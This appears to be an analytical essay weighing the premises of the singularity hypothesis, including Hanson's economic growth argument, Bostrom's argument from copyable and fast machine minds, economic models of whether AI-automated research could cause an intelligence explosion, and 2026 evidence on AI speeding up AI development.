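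The wage share shows that labour matters almost everywhere, but it does not explain why growth would stay fast. As a rough calculation, suppose an invention makes an input that absorbs a tenth of all spending free, while production still needs the other inputs in their old proportions. The money saved can buy more of those other inputs, and output rises by about 11%. If the free input had absorbed two-thirds of spending, output would triple. This large gain would happen only once, and at 3% growth the world economy triples every 37 years anyway. For growth to stay fast, Hanson needs workers that people can manufacture in growing numbers and at a falling cost.

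Present income shares can also mislead. In 1750, steam engines mostly pumped water out of mines, so anyone who judged their potential by the size of the mining industry would have dismissed them. Hanson could fairly answer that steam became important by replacing muscle in many industries, which is the kind of broad substitution he is looking for. But ruling out technologies by income share seems to work better for a particular use than for an invention as a whole. It gives a good reason to doubt that cheaper manufacturing would transform growth, and a weaker one to doubt that nanotechnology would, because people might find other uses for nanotechnology.

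Drugs, genetic changes or links between brains and computers might also pass Hanson's test if they improved human labour enough. Bostrom mentions that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who wrote an influential essay on the singularity in 1993, counted biological enhancement among the possible routes to superintelligence. But each enhanced person would still take about two decades to raise and educate.

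### A landscape of tasks

Machines have been replacing and assisting workers for centuries without an explosion in growth, so it is not obvious why smarter machines would cause one. Hanson answers this by picturing the economy's tasks as a landscape, in which height represents people's advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. Machines already do the underwater tasks better, and people and machines are equally good at the tasks along the shore. As machines become cheaper or smarter, the water rises and covers more tasks.

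Machines hurt the people whose tasks they take over. But most tasks are complements, meaning that doing one better makes the others more valuable, so people whose tasks machines haven't taken over tend to gain. When machines came to dominate car assembly in the 1920s, saddle makers and stable hands lost income. Machinists and car designers earned more, because much more money depended on a good design. Hanson thinks the gains have outweighed the losses so far.

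This could change if machines reached a point where a small further improvement would let them take over a huge number of tasks at once. Hanson expects such a point near human level if the cheapest smart machines are uploads, since an upload would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person.

Some simple algebra helps to show why. Let w be a person's hourly wage, c the hourly cost of running a machine, and a the machine's speed at a given task relative to a person's. An employer saves money by using the machine when

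c / a < w.

An upload running at normal speed would do about as much work per hour as a person on nearly every task. If uploads cost $40 an hour and people cost $30, hardly anyone will use uploads. If the cost of uploads then falls to $20, they become cheaper than people for almost every job at about the same time.

Suppose a machine does some tasks a hundred times as fast as a person and others at a hundredth of a person's speed. Its hourly cost would have to fall 10,000-fold between the first task it took over and the last. If the cost halved every year, that would take about 13 years.

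The AI systems of 2026 are much more like this uneven machine than like an upload, so Hanson's prediction of a sudden wave is weaker for them than for the technology he had in mind. The wave could still happen if developers fixed the systems' weaknesses quickly, because *a* would then rise on the slowest tasks while *c* was falling.

### Copying, cost and speed

Even if machines did each task no better than people, they would differ from people as workers because they could be copied. Bostrom estimates that copying an upload would take no longer than copying any other large piece of software, perhaps minutes or hours, and that the copy would start with all the skills and knowledge of the original. Hanson supposes that the first human-level machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

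A million human doctors need a million medical educations, whereas the owner of a machine could train a few candidates intensively and then copy the best. AI companies already do something like this when they train a model once and run it on as many chips as they can get. If training cost $1 billion and a million copies of the model were at work, training would cost $1,000 per copy. Hanson thinks the ability to make and retire workers as needed could easily double or quadruple growth rates by itself.

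Each copy still needs a computer to run on, so the cost of a worker depends mainly on the cost of computing. Hanson points out that computing costs have long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. But human workers usually become more expensive as an economy gets richer. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Hanson adds that a faster-growing economy would spend more on developing computers, which raises the separate question of self-improvement.

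Machine minds could also run faster. Bostrom suggests that better algorithms might eventually let uploads think thousands or millions of times as fast as a brain. At a thousand times human speed, a year's thinking would take less than nine hours. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, finds that the switches in 2018 computers were about 100,000 times slower than the physical limit for ordinary matter, which leaves a lot of room for faster computing.

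Faster work is valuable partly because more of it gets done, but Sandberg also describes speed thresholds below which a result is useless. A weather forecast that takes a year to compute has no value. Driverless cars, another of his examples, became able to drive in natural environments fairly suddenly, around 2006, when computers could make decisions as fast as driving requires. After that, more speed could improve an ability they already had.

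Some work cannot go much faster, however many processors are available. Calculating the paths of three bodies under gravity, for example, requires working out each moment from the one before. By contrast, a thousand processors can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The physical world also limits speed. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a one-week experiment would seem to last 19 years. Faster sensors receive less light or sound in each interval, until noise drowns the signal. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may be worse if they rest on little data. Extra speed should therefore help most with mathematics, software and other work that happens inside a computer.

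### Why more minds might be enough

Bostrom uses these properties to argue that change could be very fast even if machines never became cleverer than people. If engineers uploaded one skilled researcher, the upload could do the same intellectual work, and its owners could copy it onto any hardware they had. If hardware were plentiful, or factories could build it quickly, the supply of highly skilled labour would grow exponentially. Better algorithms would then make each upload faster. Bostrom thinks this growth in numbers and speed is enough to make the singularity hypothesis realistic. The prospect of cleverer minds adds some support, but he finds it harder to evaluate.

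This is a good way to set up the argument because it doesn't require guessing what a mind far beyond any human could achieve. People have a fair idea of what one competent engineer can do, and can imagine ten million of them without much difficulty. Hanson's growth forecast similarly assumes only that machines can do most important mental tasks as well as people. It does not depend on how quickly machine intelligence improves.

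The hardware condition is demanding, though. If the first upload needs the world's largest supercomputer, a second can't run until someone builds another like it, and the number of uploads can grow only as fast as chip production. Bostrom also writes that the less scientists understand about the brain, the more detail they have to scan and simulate, including detail that may not matter, and so the more computing power they need. An early upload made by brute force would therefore need the most hardware and be the least suited to rapid copying.

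In 2008, Hanson guessed that copying the human brain into a computer, or "uploading" it, was the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. Nobody has yet done this. A simulation he cited had 8 million neurons, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion. He was more doubtful about the alternatives he considered, such as Cyc, whose staff had spent 23 years entering common-sense knowledge into a database, mostly by hand. Progress since then has come mainly from training neural networks on large amounts of data, an approach his article does not discuss.

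Trained systems are as easy to copy as uploads would be, and they too can run fast and become cheaper. But only an upload has human-level abilities by definition, so how well Bostrom's argument applies to trained systems depends on how much of a skilled person's work they can do.

### How many workers the chips could supply

Epoch AI's researchers have estimated how quickly the supply of machine labour is growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines data on chip sales with an index of how well different chips run AI models. By this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which run agents much more efficiently than their raw computing power suggests.

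At that pace, capacity would grow about 97-fold in three years (4.6 × 4.6 × 4.6), while a human workforce growing at 1% a year would gain about 3%.

The figure of 97 is an illustration rather than a forecast, because one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of newly added chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth in agent capacity slowed to 3.5-fold in the second year and 2.5-fold in the third, capacity would grow about 40-fold over the three years. That is less than half the original figure, but still far faster than any human workforce has ever grown.

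A large multiple would mean little if there were very few agents to begin with, so *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the industry's planned hardware could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. Li and Bye started from projected shipments, for 2025 to 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, which currently limits the production of AI chips. They used these projections to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

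If the agents ran day and night on the most capable models of 2026, they would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States, by comparison, has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. These totals are high in good part because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, more than four times as long as someone with a 40-hour job.

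Li and Bye count only hours. They note that agents often work much faster than people, but the quality varies. They also note that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), argues that more agents add speed much more than they add ability. He accepts that many agents can solve many problems sooner, but finds that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He points out that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per researcher, yet ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On those figures, each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments.

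That is a striking number, but counting experiments is a crude way to measure research. AI experiments use scarce chips, so their number could stay nearly flat even if agents were making each one more useful. Naam also admits that he would like more experimental data on groups of agents. But his worry is worth taking seriously for an independent reason. A million copies of one physicist would all have the same education and presumably the same blind spots, unlike a million different physicists.

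How much Naam's objection matters for Bostrom's argument depends on what kind of work is scarce. Most wages pay for tasks that many people already know how to do, and a large supply of competent workers is useful for these tasks even if they all think alike. The objection is stronger for scientific breakthroughs, where the millionth copy of the same worker may well add nothing.

### What AI systems could do in late 2026

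Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that machines can do original intellectual work. In 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. The introduction to Naam's essay notes that many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents. If correct, this would count against Naam's view that swarms add little on hard problems. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008 by the third day.

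Ordinary mathematical research is changing too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of new preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution. Actual use may be higher, since these figures depend on what authors disclose.

AI agents also complete long software tasks that used to require an expert. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM 5.3 did this for six recent versions of Firefox and built a working attack on each for about $1,000, without human input. Exploiting such gaps used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the leading models. The researchers could not get the same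 result with Chrome.

Other abilities lag well behind. AI systems are still weaker at interpreting images than at reasoning about text, and they can fail at a task shortly after succeeding at a very similar one. Good test scores may also overstate how well the systems do at less tidy work. Naam reports that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding benchmark results had led people to expect.

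Hanson's argument from the wage share is weaker for machines that can only think, because people still do most of the world's physical work. The two-thirds of income he cites includes the pay of nurses, builders and cleaners, and such machines cannot replace most of what they do. Hanson avoids this problem by giving some of his uploads robot bodies. Without capable robots, the relevant share of income is smaller, though still much larger than the share of any sector he rules out.

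Today's systems therefore fall short of human-level machine intelligence, but it is no longer plausible that machines can never do original intellectual work. Anyone who rejects premise 2 on grounds of feasibility now has to explain why the remaining weaknesses would last when so many others have been overcome.

### Is intelligence what is missing?

A sceptic could accept this record and still doubt that "more intelligence" means anything definite. People who are brilliant at mathematics can be hopeless at managing a team or judging whom to trust. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there is no single quantity to increase, and progress in one ability may be weak evidence of progress in the others.

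Some evidence from AI systems counts against this. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that scores on different benchmarks are well correlated, even across domains. However, developers usually give a new model more computing power and better training data, which would raise most scores together even without a single underlying ability. Benchmarks also mainly cover skills that are easy to test and mark, so they are a poor guide to tact or to the judgement needed to choose a worthwhile problem.

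The argument does not need intelligence to be a single quantity. Bostrom uses the word for all the mental faculties that help people develop new technology, including creativity, the capacity for hard work and the ability to write a persuasive case for funding. Hanson's landscape is divided by task and has no overall measure of intelligence. But the broader the definition, the more a machine must be able to do to qualify, so a system that can prove theorems but cannot run a project has only part of what Bostrom means by intelligence.

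It is also unclear how often a lack of intelligence limits progress, because cleverer planners would not remove some delays. A new drug takes years to test, partly because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. A power company may have to wait for landowners to agree before it can build a line.

Hanson's "permanent shortage" is of human time and attention, not of genius. Much of the delay in a drug trial comes from finding patients, collecting records and preparing documents for regulators, and a large supply of competent workers could speed all of that up even if none of them was brilliant. But they could not make a slow disease progress faster or force a landowner to sell. Some delays would remain, and whether a few of these would hold back the whole economy is a separate question.

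The market for AI provides a partial test of whether intellectual labour is scarce. Li and Bye leave open whether demand for agents will keep up with supply or companies will end up with a glut. A lasting glut of capable agents would suggest that something other than intellectual labour was scarce. There has been little sign of one so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This is only modest evidence that intellectual labour is scarce, because falling prices probably explain some of the demand and some of the tokens may go to work of little value.

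## Whether machine intelligence would speed up its own improvement

Premise 3 is that machine intelligence may speed up its own improvement. AI research is intellectual work, so a large supply of machine workers could help build better machines. Hardly anyone disputes that AI can help with AI research, but people disagree about whether that help would grow fast enough to keep progress accelerating or would speed it up only temporarily.

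### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, that machine intelligence would speed up its own improvement. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a superintelligent machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would not need to invent anything else after the first such machine.

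Vernor Vinge argued in his 1993 essay that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. He considered more routes to it than Good did, including computer networks and close links between people and computers. Like Good, he relied on a feedback loop in which more intelligence makes it easier to create still more.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the idea as a numbered argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), so that critics could dispute it one step at a time. The argument says that people will build human-level AI, that if they do, there will be AI more intelligent than any person, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers qualified each step with the phrase "absent defeaters", to allow for wars, disasters or a decision not to go ahead.

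He supported the last step with what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Most of the argument depends on this thesis. If each generation of machines builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no generation is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

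Chalmers knew about this problem and replied that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design, as with Alan Turing and an average person. That reply seems fairly weak, because Turing was working on computers when almost everything about them was still undiscovered, and the worry is about the hundredth improvement, after researchers have made the easy ones.

On Bostrom's version of the sceptic's point, machine intelligence would bring about a posthuman condition only if intelligence grew faster than the difficulty of each further improvement, and did so for long enough. Positive feedback alone is not enough, because developers will make the easiest improvements first.

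### The condition as a formula

Economists who study innovation have a formula that expresses this condition quite well. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work it can get out of a given stock of chips, and let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

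growth rate of A = A^(−β) × R^λ.

The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort achieves. The number λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more effort is applied at the same time. If doubling the number of researchers doubled the rate of progress, λ would be 1, but economists usually expect it to be lower because researchers duplicate one another's work.

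The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times the software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A. Replacing R with A in the formula gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

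For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.8, then r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months. If β is instead 1.25, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so the tenth takes nearly five years.

Even when r is below 1, progress never stops in this model. In the example where r is 0.8, software quality eventually grows as the fourth power of time. Progress could therefore fall short of an intelligence explosion without reaching a plateau in Bostrom's sense.

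Ord points out that A in these models usually stands for efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer, and presumably would when that brought larger gains. His reasoning partly answers the objection that a million copies of one mediocre researcher may never have a great idea.

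### Estimates of r

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists provided the best-known historical evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that research had become much less productive in several fields, including farming, medicine and computer chips. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

This is compatible with a high r, even though it looks like strong evidence against an intelligence explosion. Over about four decades, chip density doubled some 20 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. By that rough calculation, r was nearly 5. Progress in chip design did not explode, because people did the research and better chips did not increase the number of engineers at anything like the same rate. Whether progress explodes depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared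 with how fast the number of researchers grows.

The evidence for AI software is much thinner. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing papers in each. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three subfields.

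Chan and colleagues average these estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, they find that progress would be ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half of full automation.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take only a little longer, nearly two years instead of one and a half. But if λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall just below 1 and there would be no acceleration. The data may determine the ratio of λ to β more precisely than either number, but it is hard to be confident with intervals this wide.

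Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates might be wrong. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the true r lower than estimated. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make the true r higher. Counting authors could cause errors in either direction, depending on how many neighbouring fields contributed.

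Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion earlier. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises their 2025 paper, argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated the research. Davidson and Houlden then tried to estimate the size of such an explosion. They gave it about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These estimates are guesses informed by a model, and they are more moderate than Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

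### When AI does only part of the research

The simple condition assumes full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration while people still do much of the work. In that case, AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stopped growing.

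They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, developers gain one point on the index by making their software about 15% more efficient. They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r about 1. Acceleration then sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic offered in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, even though the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

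The result depends heavily on its inputs. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower r. "Not yet, but getting closer" is a reasonable conclusion, though these numbers could hardly support a firmer one.

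Better models also bring in money, which buys more chips and data for the next models. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out a general condition for several technologies that feed one another. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to this case. If capability rises in proportion to software quality, their condition is roughly

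r + m > 1,

where m is the combined strength of the loops that run through money. A software loop with an r of 0.8 would fade by itself. With an m of 0.3 the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate, though more slowly because companies need years to build chip factories and data centres. Davidson and his co-authors also find that an explosion is possible in principle even if some research tasks resist automation, provided that the automation of both software and hardware research proceeds fast enough.

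### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training runs of its models. If there were a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

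Better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs, but whether that solves this problem depends on how large an experiment has to be. If a useful experiment needs 1% of the computing power of the largest training run, efficiency gains won't let a company with a fixed stock of chips run more experiments a year, because it will use those gains to train a more capable model, and the experiments have to grow with the model. If a small experiment of fixed size is enough, each gain in efficiency lets the company run more of them.

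In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues take the limited data to mean that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow with the largest training runs. But they note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that AI researchers might find better ways to do this.

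Some software improvements also work much better on large computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, better software raises capability until A reaches 10 and C reaches 100. After that, no amount of further software research helps until the company gets more chips.

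They also offer an innocent explanation. Developers have had more computing power every year, so they have looked for methods that work well with more of it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other methods, though nobody knows how many exist. This seems the most serious objection to a fast explosion driven by software alone, because a high r estimated while chips were plentiful may not last when chips are scarce.

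### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. He regards this as an extraordinary claim and thinks that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gave enough evidence for it. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up everything else, and that physical limits restrict how far computers can improve. He also points to tasks on which exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance.

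Thorstad is right that the early versions of the argument contained very little evidence about returns to research. The estimates of r are an attempt to supply that evidence, but they describe progress made by people over a limited range, so they can't show that r would stay above 1 for as long as the hypothesis requires.

How long the speed-up must last depends on what one wants to show. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, a tenfold increase in the pace of progress needs about eight and a half doublings, or a 360-fold improvement in software. Developers have achieved gains of that size before. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. A speed-up lasting eight or nine doublings therefore seems much easier to defend than growth to many orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence.

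The objection from linear performance is weaker than it looks, because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord explains that the Elo scale used for chess is logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises steadily has exponentially growing odds of beating a fixed opponent. Most measures of intelligence also depend on the choice of scale in this way. But this weakens the case for an explosion too, since someone who sees exponential progress may only have chosen a convenient scale.

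Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient would still reduce the total computing power needed by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which AI speeds up one part of the work until the other part uses nearly all the computing power. The spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve that part too.

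Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. Developers increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at problems, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. But in biology, checking an idea may require an experiment that lasts months.

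### How short can each round get?

Each round of improvement takes time, and Ord thinks most models neglect this. He uses "generation time" for how long an improved system takes to help produce the next improvement. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described the extreme case in 1985. If computers do the work of speeding up computers, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total.

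Now suppose no round can take less than three months, about as long as a large training run often takes today. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months. After that, every doubling takes three months, so speed rises 16-fold a year. Growth this fast is still exponential, so speed never reaches infinity.

Ord proves that growth can reach infinity on a particular date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough, which he thinks is very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI takes over more of the work, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off as the systems approach some limit.

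That limit might be well short of perfect intelligence. The best possible neural network might still be far worse than a kind of system nobody has discovered, or the available training data might leave out skills that people learn by doing. An intelligence explosion would lead to a posthuman condition only if the levelling off came late enough. This is the second half of Bostrom's condition, and no estimate of r can establish it.

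### How much AI research does AI do?

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the work at the leading companies. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

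OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run.

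Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But AI now does more than carry out other people's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025.

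It is harder to say how much faster all this makes research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Code is only one part of research, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, has tried to work out what such a rise implies. If other work had to grow in step with the code, faster coding could raise the amount of code only so far. For example, an engineer who spent half of each week on planning and meetings could at most double the code they produced. An eightfold rise suggests that other work does not limit coding this strictly, or that engineers now produce a lot of code they would not previously have thought worth writing.

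Staff surveys are not much better evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence, partly because few people took part and people find it hard to estimate their own gains. Even an accurate figure would need converting into overall progress. Anthropic thought that progress would double only if AI made its staff about 40 times as productive, ten times the fourfold gain they reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up the staff's work fivefold would be enough. Productivity figures can't show how close an intelligence explosion is when informed people disagree about the conversion by a factor of eight.

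### Has progress sped up?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure more directly how fast its models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

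Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

The choice of starting date can matter even more. Before METR's visit, Anthropic had published trends for its models up to Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began one model later. The 67.4 figure deserves little weight because it is based on the increase between two models released two months apart.

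When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Epoch AI's public index shows a similar speed-up. Epoch AI had estimated the index's earlier trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of November 2025, scored 154, and Epoch AI's newsletter of November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. If the two scores are comparable, that is a gain of 20 points in a year, or 1.4 times the earlier trend. But Epoch AI gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro's score, so the true gain could be as low as 16 points, barely faster than the earlier trend.

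A speed-up of this size has also happened before with little help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score began improving nearly twice as fast in April 2024, when AI could do very little research without help. It links that change to the rise of models that reason step by step before answering, and to more training by trial and error. Something similar could explain part of the speed-up in late 2025, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to it.

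AI could double the pace of research without causing an intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, research could run twice as fast for a while before the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down again. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising even when human effort and the supply of chips were not growing. Nobody has been able to observe this, because AI companies have been expanding both as fast as they can. The evidence makes premise 3 plausible, and likely if "speed up" means something modest, but the case for an intelligence explosion is still mostly theoretical.

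Any runaway improvement might also be narrow, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, because the loop only needs AI to get better at the work that improves AI. Programs that optimise training methods can test a change and get immediate feedback. The same systems might improve much more slowly at managing a hospital or negotiating a contract, where good feedback is rare. Premise 3 would then be true, but most of the economy would change much less than people would expect from the benchmarks.

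## Whether the whole economy would speed up

Premise 4 is that the whole economy would then grow much faster than it does now. This would require machines to replace workers across most industries as well as in AI research, and economists disagree about how much growth that would bring.

### When output can buy workers

An economy can't grow quickly for long just by building ordinary machines. Firms can invest part of their output in more equipment, but the number of workers hardly changes, so each new machine adds less than the one before. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, imagines handing out more and more high-quality laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually everyone who could use one has one.

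AI that could replace workers would remove this limit, because firms could then buy workers as well as equipment. Doubling the stock of machines, including the AI workers, would roughly double output. Ignoring wear and tear,

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines.

The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year. If people reinvest a fifth of output, growing that fast requires each dollar of machines to produce $1.50 a year. The American economy produces roughly 40 cents a year per dollar of capital, even with human workers. Explosive growth therefore depends on AI workers that cost very little compared with what they produce.

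Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how little. They supposed that an AI worker would do as much as the average American worker, and that neither technology nor hardware prices would improve. Growth then passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output reinvested. They took a best guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and calculated that enough hardware to match it would cost about $15,000. At that price, reinvesting 20% of output is enough, and Western countries have historically saved about that much.

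The estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain. If matching a brain takes ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs $150,000 and no possible saving rate is high enough. That might only cause a delay, since hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years and at that rate would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

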